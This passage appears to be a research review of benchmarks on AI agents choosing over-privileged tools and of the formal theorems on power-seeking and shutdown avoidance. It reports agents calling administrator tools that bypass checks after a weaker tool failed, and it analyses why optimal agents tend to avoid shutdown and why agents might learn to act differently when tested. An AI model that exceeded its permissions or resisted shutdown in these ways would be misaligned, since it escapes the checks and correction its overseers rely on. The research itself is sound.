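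Agents turned to stronger tools more often after weaker ones failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 more after trying one weaker tool and in another 35 after trying two. In one case, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool returned a message that its service was briefly unreachable and that the agent should retry. Instead, the agent called an administrator's tool that forced the entry through and bypassed every check, although it had not yet tried two other ordinary enrolment tools.

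Yang and colleagues also grouped the tasks by what the stronger tools added. Most models were most likely to choose tools that gave them administrator powers or skipped a safety check, and least likely to choose tools that acted on more people or systems than the task involved. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, the highest rate was for tools that made a permanent change where a temporary one would do (16.5% and 6.6%). Those choices would matter most for Persistence, but these rates represent only about 15 and 6 tasks.

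### When a broader tool is easier to use

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents overreach even when nothing fails. The test covers email, online shopping and file management, and it uses skills, written guides that tell an agent how to do a type of job and what the job permits. In the first part, ten models chose one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. In the second, they received a skill and its full guide and listed the tools they would use for each of 1,543 requests. Every skill and tool had a privilege level from 0 (looking) to 4 (bulk or administrative control). The models could not see these levels, and the prompts did not tell them to prefer the lowest.

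The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests in the first part and on 45.2% to 66.6% in the second. The wording of the request had a large effect. In the first part, the models failed on 3.3% to 16.7% of plain requests, but on 75.3% to 87.3% of requests that sounded broader than they were.

Li and colleagues trace the overreach in the second part to three causes:

- Broader tools often need less filling in. To count unread emails, the narrow tool needs the name of a folder and an account, while a tool that summarises the whole mailbox needs nothing. When the broad tool was the easier one, failure rates were 75.0% to 97.8%.
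- Some requests name several targets. Asked to find emails about a budget in two folders, GPT-5.4 searched every folder in every account at once, when two narrow searches would have done.
- Some requests mention a feature that the narrow tool lacks. Asked for an urgent, high-priority email, a model switched to a more powerful sending tool because it had a priority setting.

The last case is debatable. Li and colleagues consider the priority flag an optional extra, but the user asked for it, so a reasonable assistant might conclude that the narrow tool was not enough. FORTIS assumes that each request has exactly one smallest sufficient set of tools. Two reviewers who checked 200 requests initially agreed on 193, which gives the assumption some support, but the smallest set is less clear in real systems. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Google's catalogue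 of 517 programming interfaces often lists several permissions that would each authorise an operation, and leaves the choice to the developer. If each of two permissions covers something the other does not, neither is the smaller.

The scoring also inflates the rates. In the second part, an answer counted as over-privileged if it contained any tool outside the reference set, so even an unnecessary but harmless tool would count. Empty and unreadable answers also counted as failures. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate in the second part, 66.6%, but the lowest rate of over-privilege, 43.8%, because it gave no usable answer to 22.8% of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was over-privileged in 56.0% of its answers in the second part, compared with 2.6% in the test by Yang and colleagues. Neither number is a good estimate of how often the model overreaches in an office.

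Li and colleagues conclude that agents treat written limits as advice, so software outside the model has to enforce them. Other evidence suggests that agents can follow a limit when the task itself states it. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes the junk files along with the only copy of some working passwords. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that the study covered 500 such tasks in about 7,500 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code took unrequested actions in none of its runs when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the prompt lacked that statement, which most users would not think to include.

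### Labels and training

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested two simple remedies. They reran the 544 tasks on eight models, for a total of 27,456 runs. In one condition, they labelled each tool's description with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In another, they told the model to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level before moving up. They also tested the two together. The table gives the percentage of tasks in each condition on two measures. "Early use" is the rate that Yang and colleagues defined, and "any use" adds the tasks in which the agent called a stronger tool after trying all three weaker ones.

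| Model | Early use, no labels | Early use, labels | Early use, labels and instruction | Any use, no labels | Any use, labels | Any use, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 51.3 |
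| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 |

Labels cut early use by up to 19.3 percentage points. A control label of the same form that gave only the tool's response time did not reduce early use on any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege, not the extra text. But the labels mostly delayed use of the stronger tool. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools, got three errors and switched to the same stronger one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first weaker tool, which worked.

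The original rate misses much of the stronger-tool use counted in the columns for any use. Kimi K2.5 used a stronger tool early in 18.0% of tasks but at some point in 87.3%, although every weaker tool would have worked on a second call. Some low scores also have mundane explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, so it completed only 19.9% of tasks. That is safe, but it leaves the user to do the work. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that did not exist after its first error. Its rate was 12.9%, compared with 55.9% in the original study on the same tasks, so a model's score can depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

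Training has also reduced excess access, though mainly in situations that resemble the training. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's over-privilege rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0% after training on tasks designed like the test. General safety training taught a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests but didn't lower its over-privilege rate, which rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, on 1,500 tasks that involved running real commands in a sealed environment. They decided in advance how much authority each task needed, in areas such as changing files, reaching outside systems and reading secrets, and reduced the reward when the model used more. Across 2,896 attempts at 500 new tasks, successful runs that used excess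 authority fell from 132 (4.56%) to 23 (0.79%), and the model also completed more tasks. These figures come from the best of three training runs.

The same training left the model's rate on the 544 tool-choice tasks almost unchanged, at 45.2% before and 45.0% after. So whatever restraint the model learned from those 1,500 training tasks did not carry over to an unfamiliar set of tools. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them styled after the tool-choice test, with temporary failures and tempting shortcuts. Its rate fell to 38.1%, and adding an instruction to follow least privilege lowered it to 26.7%. Companies use agents in far more varied settings than any training set covers, which limits how much of the total excess access this method could remove.

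### A taste for power or for tools that work

Most of this behaviour looks like a preference for tools that work. The eight models in Parkinson and colleagues' study chose a stronger tool first, before anything had failed, in 0.2% to 12.9% of tasks, compared with half for a random choice. In a version of the test where no tool failed, the two smaller Qwen models used a stronger tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. Labels that identified the most powerful tools made models use them less at first. An agent that valued access for its own sake should have used them more, but the labels described power as a drawback, so this is not a neutral test.

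A preference for tools that work can still be a narrow instrumental tendency like those in the shutdown experiments, because the agent uses broad access to finish its task. It could also be a learned habit, if training rewards finished tasks and doesn't penalize excess access.

An agent's reason for switching to a stronger tool hardly matters to the total effect, because an administrator's tool skips the same checks whether the agent called it out of habit or after careful thought. Suppose that in one task in a hundred (an invented figure), a tool fails while a stronger one is available, and that agents switch in 16% of those cases, as GPT-5.2 did. In ten million tasks, agents would use a stronger tool than they needed about 16,000 times.

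The cause matters much more for how the number would change as agents improve. If agents reach for stronger tools because weaker ones fail or are awkward to use, the behaviour should become rarer as tools become more reliable and agents learn to retry. If they do it because they recognise what broad access is good for, better agents would see more uses for it, including for later tasks. They might also learn to tell when somebody is checking. The behaviour could then become rarer in tests while the remaining cases became more useful to the agents and harder to find.

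The comparisons between models don't settle whether overreach grows with ability, but they show no sign of a steady increase, which is mildly reassuring. In the reruns, Qwen3.5-397B used stronger tools early less often than two much smaller Qwen models, but the middle-sized model did so more often than the smallest. In FORTIS, Claude Opus 4.7 overreached less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when choosing both skills and tools. GPT-5.4 overreached more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini when choosing skills (52.7% against 45.5%) but less often when choosing tools (43.8% against 58.8%).

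But these tests could hardly show whether agents take extra access in order to use it later, because each task stood alone and the access had no use afterward. A better test would offer two tools that both work on the first try and take equal effort, but only the stronger one would leave the agent with access it could use again. Researchers could tell some agents to expect more work and others that this was their last task. If the first group chose the stronger tool more often, a preference for tools that work could not explain the difference.

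## What the power-seeking theorems prove about one agent

Tests on real models show how a few dozen systems behave, but not whether agents with other goals would lean the same way. Since 2019, several researchers have studied that more general question by proving theorems about a single idealised agent whose goal nobody knows in advance. Under certain conditions, more of the agent's possible goals are best served by keeping options open than by closing them off. Avoiding shutdown is the main example, since an agent that is off has no options left.

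### States, policies and rewards

The theorems describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached the current state. For the agent that moved the customer records, one state might be "records moved, key active", and cancelling the key would lead to "records moved, key cancelled".

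A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. In these theorems, a reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which is higher for states the goal favours. Rewards arrive over many steps, and a discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later ones count. At a γ of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, and a reward two steps later for 81%. An optimal policy has the highest average discounted total reward of any policy.

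In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) fixed the states and actions, varied the reward function, and worked out which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Engineers usually start from one reward function and look for its optimal policy.

### How POWER measures a position

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they write their formal measure of it in capitals. The POWER of a state is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

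POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward there, and V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward any policy could collect starting from s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The total would grow without limit as γ approached 1, so the factor in front turns it into an average per step.

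Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a state it can never leave collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between two such states, it takes the better one, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3. With a choice of k permanent states, POWER is k/(k+1). An extra option therefore adds little to the POWER of an agent that already has many. The second option adds 1/6, and the eleventh adds less than 1/100.

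The result depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be off, the off state has the highest POWER. The formula also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which the reader buys a winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say the reader has the power to win the lottery. For agents with limited knowledge, they define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal one. Its value rises as the agent learns.

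### An agent told to shut down

Suppose an operator tells an agent in a corridor to shut down. The agent can comply, or it can carry on and then enter either a left room or a right room. Each of these three endings is permanent, and the agent cares only about which one it reaches. The rewards for the three endings are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties.

Each ending then has an equal chance of being the best, so shutdown is best for one third of goals and staying on is best for two thirds. With k endings other than shutdown, staying on is best for k/(k+1) of goals, which is 90% for nine and 99% for ninety-nine. POWER is also higher while the agent can still choose a room (2/3) than once it is off (1/2). Staying on is best for most goals because two of the three endings keep the agent on, and the example doesn't assume any fear of being off.

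The share of goals that favour carrying on also depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the agent also collects a reward in the corridor, one step before it reaches a room, and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. It then compares the reward for being off with a weighted average of the corridor's reward (weight 1 − γ) and the better room's reward (weight γ). If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share is 1/2 + γ/6. That is two thirds for a perfectly patient agent, 58% at a γ of 0.5, and half for an agent that looks only one step ahead.

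### What "most goals" means in the theorem

The main theorem of Turner and colleagues covers much larger environments, including ones where the agent ends in a repeating loop of states. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, the theorem compares two sets of outcomes the agent could reach in the long run, one larger than the other. The symmetry condition requires the larger set to contain a copy of the smaller, meaning that swapping pairs of states can turn every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger. Any other outcomes that could be optimal must share no states with either set. If these conditions hold, for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to do best in the larger set as in the smaller.

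"Most" here refers to the versions of a reward function made by reassigning its numbers among the states. In the corridor, rewards of 10, 5 and 0 yield six versions, of which two put the 10 on shutdown and four put it on a room. The theorem guarantees that, for any reward function, at least as many versions favour the larger set as the smaller. The proof pairs each version that makes the smaller set best with one that makes the larger set best, using the swap of states that maps the smaller set into the larger. No two versions get the same partner, so the second group is at least as large as the first.

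Shutdown is a single inescapable state, so it can be mapped onto any other permanent ending. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this type tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, going left towards a ghost ends the game, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive. The same reasoning applies to any one resting place. A robot that can idle at many spots in a room will tend not to stay at any particular one forever. However, it can visit that spot and leave, whereas it can't leave the off state.

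A related result holds at every discount rate, but its condition is much stricter. The futures available after one action must contain a step-by-step copy of those available after the other. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy. In the corridor, the agent reaches a room one step later than it would reach shutdown, so this result doesn't apply.

Even where the theorem holds, the action with more POWER need not be the best one for most goals. An appendix describes an agent with two routes. One leads to a position with access to three final states, and its POWER is 3/4. The other leads more directly to a position with access to only two of those three, and its POWER is 2/3. The direct route is still optimal with probability 2/3, because for most goals the best final state can be reached by both routes, and the route through the more powerful position is longer. An agent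 with a narrow job is often in this situation. For example, an administrator's tool might give the agent many more options but be the longer way to rename one employee's manager.

### Agents that do not choose the best action

Real agents are rarely optimal, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the requirement that they be. It considered any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function, the data for a training run or a number on a dial. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing the settings moves its choice from the first set to the second.

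The exact definition counts the ways to do this. Here A is the outcome "shut down" and B is the set of other endings. A procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if every setting that makes it prefer A has n rearrangements that make it prefer B, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n make it prefer B for every one that makes it prefer A. With n = 2, as in the corridor, at least two thirds of the rearrangements that produce a preference make it prefer staying on.

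Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers some very crude agents. One of their examples is a dial numbered 1 to 6 that sends Pac-Man into the ghost at 1 and to safety at every other number. Another procedure ignores its settings and picks an ending at random. It survives two times in three, so it "tends to seek power" in the theorem's sense, although it has no goal that survival could serve. The theorem therefore cannot distinguish an instrumental tendency from indifference to the outcome.

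The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that always chooses the ghost, because no setting changes its choice. An agent that accepted every genuine order to stop, whatever its task, would be inflexible in the same way, which would be desirable. Developers try to build agents that can take on different tasks but always accept shutdown, and the mathematics doesn't rule that out. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable.

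The count n also affects how strong the guarantee is. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) summarises the result as the share of settings that lead to power-seeking growing with the power at stake, so slight gains give a weaker guarantee. If one action opens 101 equally promising endings and another opens a different 100, the first is best for 50.2% of goals, which is a very small lean in the sense of the Tendency premise.

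### Goals that training leaves open

Developers train an agent rather than choosing its goal at random, and training should rule out many of the goals that make shutdown unattractive. The training reward changes the network, but the agent will not necessarily pursue that reward afterwards. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) accounts for training by defining the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

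Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The behaviour the agent learned fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When testers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Training could not distinguish the two goals because they led to the same actions in every situation the agent had seen.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. The rewards of the states it can reach never affected its behaviour in training, so rearranging them keeps a goal compatible with training. Suppose a goal makes shutdown the best choice, and we swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. In their model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once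 but the other one repeatedly, so a patient enough agent now does better by carrying on. If n states allow such a swap, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

How patient the agent must be depends on the state. If the agent needs three steps to get there and can then stay, its discounted visits add up to 8.1 at a γ of 0.9, and the swap works. At a γ of 0.5 they add up to only 0.5, and the state no longer counts towards n.

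Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it at random from the goals compatible with training. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the numbers of states and actions are finite, and that the discount factor γ is high. Their strongest assumption is that the new situation has no connection to anything in training. This fits less well for an office agent that met thousands of stop orders and expired credentials during training, because those cases have already excluded some goals. The result fits best when an agent meets something its developers never thought of. The experiments with tool choice give this some support, since Tu and Tu's training in restraint on one set of tasks hardly changed behaviour on a test with unfamiliar tools.

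### Options that cost something

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow warned that "power is useful" can be true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, more of it can never hurt. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Gallow's remark that "cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable" and accepts that the simplest results are elementary. He still thinks they are informative, because an agent that strictly gains from a better position will give something up, or take some risk, to reach it.

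The condition that options carry no penalty matters a great deal in practice. For example, information obtained without penalty never leaves an ideal agent worse off, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Reading a long file takes time, though, so the guarantee no longer holds. Likewise, if carrying on in the corridor has a penalty of c, and rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour carrying on becomes 2/3 − c + c³/3. A penalty of 0.1 reduces the share from 67% to 57%, and above about 0.17 most goals favour shutdown.

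When the gain is slight, small drawbacks matter even more. Suppose the customer-records agent could reach a hundred endings whether or not it cancelled its key, and one more only if it kept the key. If all 101 endings are equally likely to be the best, one goal in 101 favours keeping the key, and the other hundred give no reason to choose either way. Any drawback of keeping it, such as a small risk that an auditor objects, would make those hundred favour cancelling. But if cancelling takes an extra step, all 101 goals favour keeping the key. Companies can often decide which situation an agent is in, for instance by making keys expire unless the agent applies to renew them.

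### Which position gives more power

Tarsney avoids the assumptions about repeated rewards and discounting. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and assigns each final outcome a value, or utility. To represent ignorance about these utilities, he assumes that any given value is equally likely for every outcome and that every pattern of values is possible except indifference to everything. The agent has more power in a position from which it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

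If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with such random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival nearly always offers more than destruction in this sense, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by being destroyed. If a position widens the range of what the agent can get in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

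These comparisons rarely apply to real choices, most of which open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. His proof compares two abilities. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first ability lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first ability, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it only an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Whether more agents would choose the first or the second depends on how many like most of the outcomes and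 how many like only a few.

Power is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome it liked, because such power would hinder hardly any goal. Tarsney thinks the same result might be of relatively little use for predicting how agents will behave in a world with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for such control and pursuing power is risky and closes off things like a quiet private life.

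That limitation applies directly to the argument from small tendencies, whose agents are office assistants with a spare credential, far from absolute power. Some of their choices are still unusually clear cases. An agent with an active key can usually do everything that an agent without one can do, since it can leave the key unused. The theory therefore predicts a weak preference for keeping the key, as long as nobody penalises the agent for keeping it and the key might later be useful for its goal.

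### From open options to disempowerment

Thorstad objects that the theorems concern the wrong claim. An agent's resistance to shutdown matters most if the agent already has a goal that threatens people, and the theorems do not show that it would have one. An agent that puts itself in the best position to achieve its goals might have a harmless goal, such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

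Thorstad also draws on Gallow, who found a tendency to prefer choices that leave more choices later. Taking control from people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. An agent that prefers to keep its options open also need not want as many as possible.

More power for one party doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but he doesn't specify the exact conditions. The theorems therefore leave the Transfer premise open.

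One of the two illustrations in Turner's dissertation is a future without a single dominant agent, in which thousands of narrow systems that are hard to remove compete for people's money and attention until humanity has effectively lost control. He calls the details implausibly specific. His theorems do not model this situation, because they describe one agent and treat everyone else as part of its environment.

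### A share of goals is not a rate

The shares the theorems yield depend on how we divide the world into states. If we count fifty separate resting places in the corridor's left room instead of one, the number of endings other than shutdown rises from 2 to 51, and the share of goals that favour carrying on rises from 67% to 98%, even though the agent and the building have not changed.

Thorstad turns this into a dilemma by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Either that is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents retire, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do. A defender could reply that we should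 count only differences between states that are likely to matter for real goals, and that a running agent can reach more states that differ in those ways. This seems right, but the theorems don't help identify which differences those are.

Another problem is treating every rearrangement of a goal as equally likely. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but his upbringing and ability to learn make that swap much less likely than his present values. If his options also include blackmail and murder, most rearrangements favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, a training process that teaches an agent to accept shutdown, even imperfectly, does not pick from all rearrangements at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards and that some rearrangements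 are more likely than others, but they think it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow concludes that random desires produce biases, not guarantees. He also questions how strong the biases are and how much they depend on the choice of distribution. Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents' goals are random, but he replies that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. A slight bias could also matter for large numbers of ordinary agents, but only if it holds across the tasks they actually perform. Instances of one model share a disposition, so even if two thirds of possible goals favour carrying on, a million instances might all carry on or all stop.

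The share also doesn't measure how much an agent would give up to get the outcome it prefers. In the corridor, the share is two thirds whether rewards range from 0 to 1 or only from 0.49 to 0.51. On average, being able to choose a room is worth 1/6 more than being off in the first case and 1/300 more in the second, so in the second case a penalty fifty times smaller would be enough to make the agent accept shutdown. The theorems show which options most possible goals favor when no option carries a penalty, but the strength of that preference has to be established in some other way.

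Anyone who claims that a given model leans towards keeping power has to measure that tendency in the model itself. In the trials by Biyani and colleagues, models confirmed that a stop order was genuine and then carried on anyway in less than 1% of cases. This does not contradict the two-thirds figure for the corridor, because the two figures measure different things. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which treats the instrumental convergence thesis as conditional, concludes that the philosophical criticisms do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden".

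## From one optimal agent to many weak ones

The best-known theorems on power-seeking describe a single agent that always chooses the best action. A claim about a million office assistants must also account for the fact that real agents often choose badly, that many of them may share a goal, that they affect one another, and that a tendency to seek power can be real but too small to matter. Researchers have published theorems about agents that choose badly and about players who compete, along with a few simulations. Nobody seems to have combined these results into one theorem about a large population of weak agents.

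### Agents that often choose badly

The simplest model of a weak optimiser is the Boltzmann chooser, which favours better options but doesn't always pick them. Suppose it has to decide whether to keep an access key or cancel it. If keeping the key is better for its goal by an amount d, it keeps the key with probability

P(keep) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

where b is the strength of optimisation. When b is 0 the agent tosses a coin, and when b is very large it almost always takes the better option. Only the product of b and d matters, so a careless agent with a good reason to keep the key acts just like a careful agent with a poor one.

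If the product is 0.04, each agent has a 0.51 probability of keeping its keys. Among a million agents that choose independently, about 510,000 will keep their keys, with a standard deviation of about 500. That is twenty standard deviations above half, so it is virtually certain that a majority will keep their keys. In a group of a hundred such agents, a majority would do so only about 54% of the time, and in a group of ten thousand, about 98% of the time.

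Adding agents makes the direction of the lean certain but doesn't make the lean larger. Each agent is still one percentage point more likely to keep its key than if it had flipped a coin, and about 500,000 of the 510,000 keys would remain even if the agents had no lean. If a small drawback turned the product into −0.04, about 490,000 agents would keep their keys, and a majority would just as surely cancel them. So the outcome for the whole population can depend on details of the rules that hardly change any one agent's behaviour.

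Turner and Tadepalli proved that their counting result covers Boltzmann choosers, agents that accept any ending above some threshold, agents that draw a few endings at random and take the best, and even agents that always pick the worst.

There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to shutdown and two other endings. A Boltzmann chooser with b = 1 stays on more than 99% of the time in the four assignments where shutdown is worth 5 or 0, and less than 1% of the time in the two where it is worth 10. Averaged over all six, it stays on two thirds of the time, the same as a perfect optimiser. This is because each ending gets each reward equally often, so any agent that chooses based only on the rewards will pick shutdown a third of the time on average.

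The result also depends on whether agents choose destinations or single moves. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game in which the player can make five moves. Suppose that only one of the five, climbing down a ladder, keeps the player alive. An agent that picks a random destination and then steers towards it will nearly always survive, since nearly every destination requires survival. An agent that picks a random move will die four times in five. Agents built on language models choose one step at a time, so counting the distant outcomes that require survival may be a poor way to predict what the weaker ones do.

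The corridor example from the single-agent theorems shows how much this matters. With rewards between 0 and 1, carrying on yields 1/6 more reward on average, provided the agent then picks the better room. A Boltzmann chooser with b equal to 0.24 will carry on about 51% of the time, and this rises towards two thirds as b grows. But if the agent uses the same b to choose between the rooms, and takes this into account when deciding whether to carry on, the second choice adds only about 0.01 to its expected reward. It then carries on about 50.06% of the time. Among a million agents, the number carrying on would exceed half by about 600, barely more than the standard deviation of 500.

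Options are worth little to an agent that will use them badly. For such weak agents, doubling the strength of optimisation roughly quadruples the lean towards keeping options open, because the agent both values the options more and acts on that value more reliably. This scaling is reassuring about weak agents but less so about their stronger successors. An agent that overrates its own future choices would lean further than the calculation suggests.

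Some agents are too weak to have the tendency at all. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never gets out of the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, whatever reward it trains on, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Changing the reward probably can redirect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli also don't see how to apply their main theorem to an agent that sees only part of an unlimited environment, which roughly describes an assistant working in a company's computer systems.

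### One goal or a million

The two-thirds figure means something different when agents share a goal. If a million agents in the corridor each draw a goal independently, about 667,000 avoid shutdown, give or take a few hundred. If they all share one goal, the expected number is the same, but there is a two-thirds chance that all of them avoid shutdown and a one-third chance that none does.

Reality probably lies between these extremes. Suppose ten models have 100,000 instances each, and each model has its own goal. The expected number of agents that avoid shutdown is still 667,000, but the standard deviation is now about 149,000, and there is an 8% chance that fewer than half avoid it.

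The theorems point towards the shared case. Turner and Tadepalli treat the ability to be redirected as a property of the training process, and power-seeking as a property of the agent it produces. The random draw happens once per training run, and everyone who uses the resulting model gets the same draw. Krakovna and Kramar likewise treat training as a single pick from the goals that fit the agent's behaviour.

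But users then give the instances different tasks. If an instance keeps a key because of something in its task, a million instances are closer to a million independent draws. The shutdown experiments with maths problems favoured this reading, since the models seemed to be protecting their current task. Any deployed agent presumably gets goals from both its training and its task. None of the theorems covers a population of agents that share a disposition from training but have separate tasks.

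The near-certain majority in the key example depends heavily on independence. If any two agents' choices had a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, the standard deviation would rise from 500 to about 50,000. That is five times the expected excess of 10,000, so a majority would keep their keys only about 58% of the time. A common set of instructions or a new version of a popular model could easily produce that much correlation. The average outcome doesn't change, so correlation matters for estimating the worst year but not the expected number of stray keys.

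### Agents that copy one another

Agents with separate goals can still end up making the same choice if they see what the others do. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) describes groups of language-model agents choosing between two options. The probability that an agent favours the first option depends on the average opinion of the group, m, which runs from −1 when everyone favours the second option to +1 when everyone favours the first:

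P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

Here tanh is a standard S-shaped function, and β, the majority force, is how strongly an agent follows the group. The formula is another form of the Boltzmann chooser's, with 2βm in place of b × d, so agreement with the majority replaces the advantage. Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of magnets. The group drifts to a shared option when β is above 1 and never settles on one when β is below 1.

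The study concerned opinions, but a slight lean can be added to its formula. Suppose the product of b and d is 0.04 for each agent, and each agent also sees the others' choices about keys. Without any copying, 51% keep their keys. The share rises to only 52% at a majority force of 0.5 and to 59% at 0.9, but it reaches about 85% at 1.2. At 1.2, a group in which most agents already cancel their keys can also remain that way, with about 19% keeping them. A faint lean could therefore determine which habit a population adopts from an even start, though it couldn't overturn an established one. These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment, since the agents in the study had no keys to keep or cancel.

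The jump requires a majority force above 1, and for most models in the study the force weakened as the group grew. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, similarly reports that larger groups of agents struggle to reach consensus unless the agents have strong language abilities. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. An agent reading a list of opinions recognises a 75–25 majority however long the list is, but it loses the ability to detect a narrow majority as the list grows. Agents in a large group would therefore probably miss a 51–49 split. They might detect it if they were given the totals, since the difficulty lies in counting the opinions in a list. Most office agents today don't even have a list, because they never see what other companies' agents do with their keys.

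### Power among competing players

Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the formal measure of power to several players who act at the same moment. At the start of the game, each player receives a type, which fixes its goal, drawn from a distribution that everyone knows. The players then choose their actions, and each gets a reward that depends on its own type and on everybody's actions. A strategy, written σ, lays down what a player does for each type it might have. The definition is

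POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

where f is the reward that player i can expect if it has type t and takes action a while all the others follow their strategies, σ₋ᵢ. The maximum is over the player's own actions, and E is the average over its types. POWER is thus what a player could get by choosing perfectly, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed.

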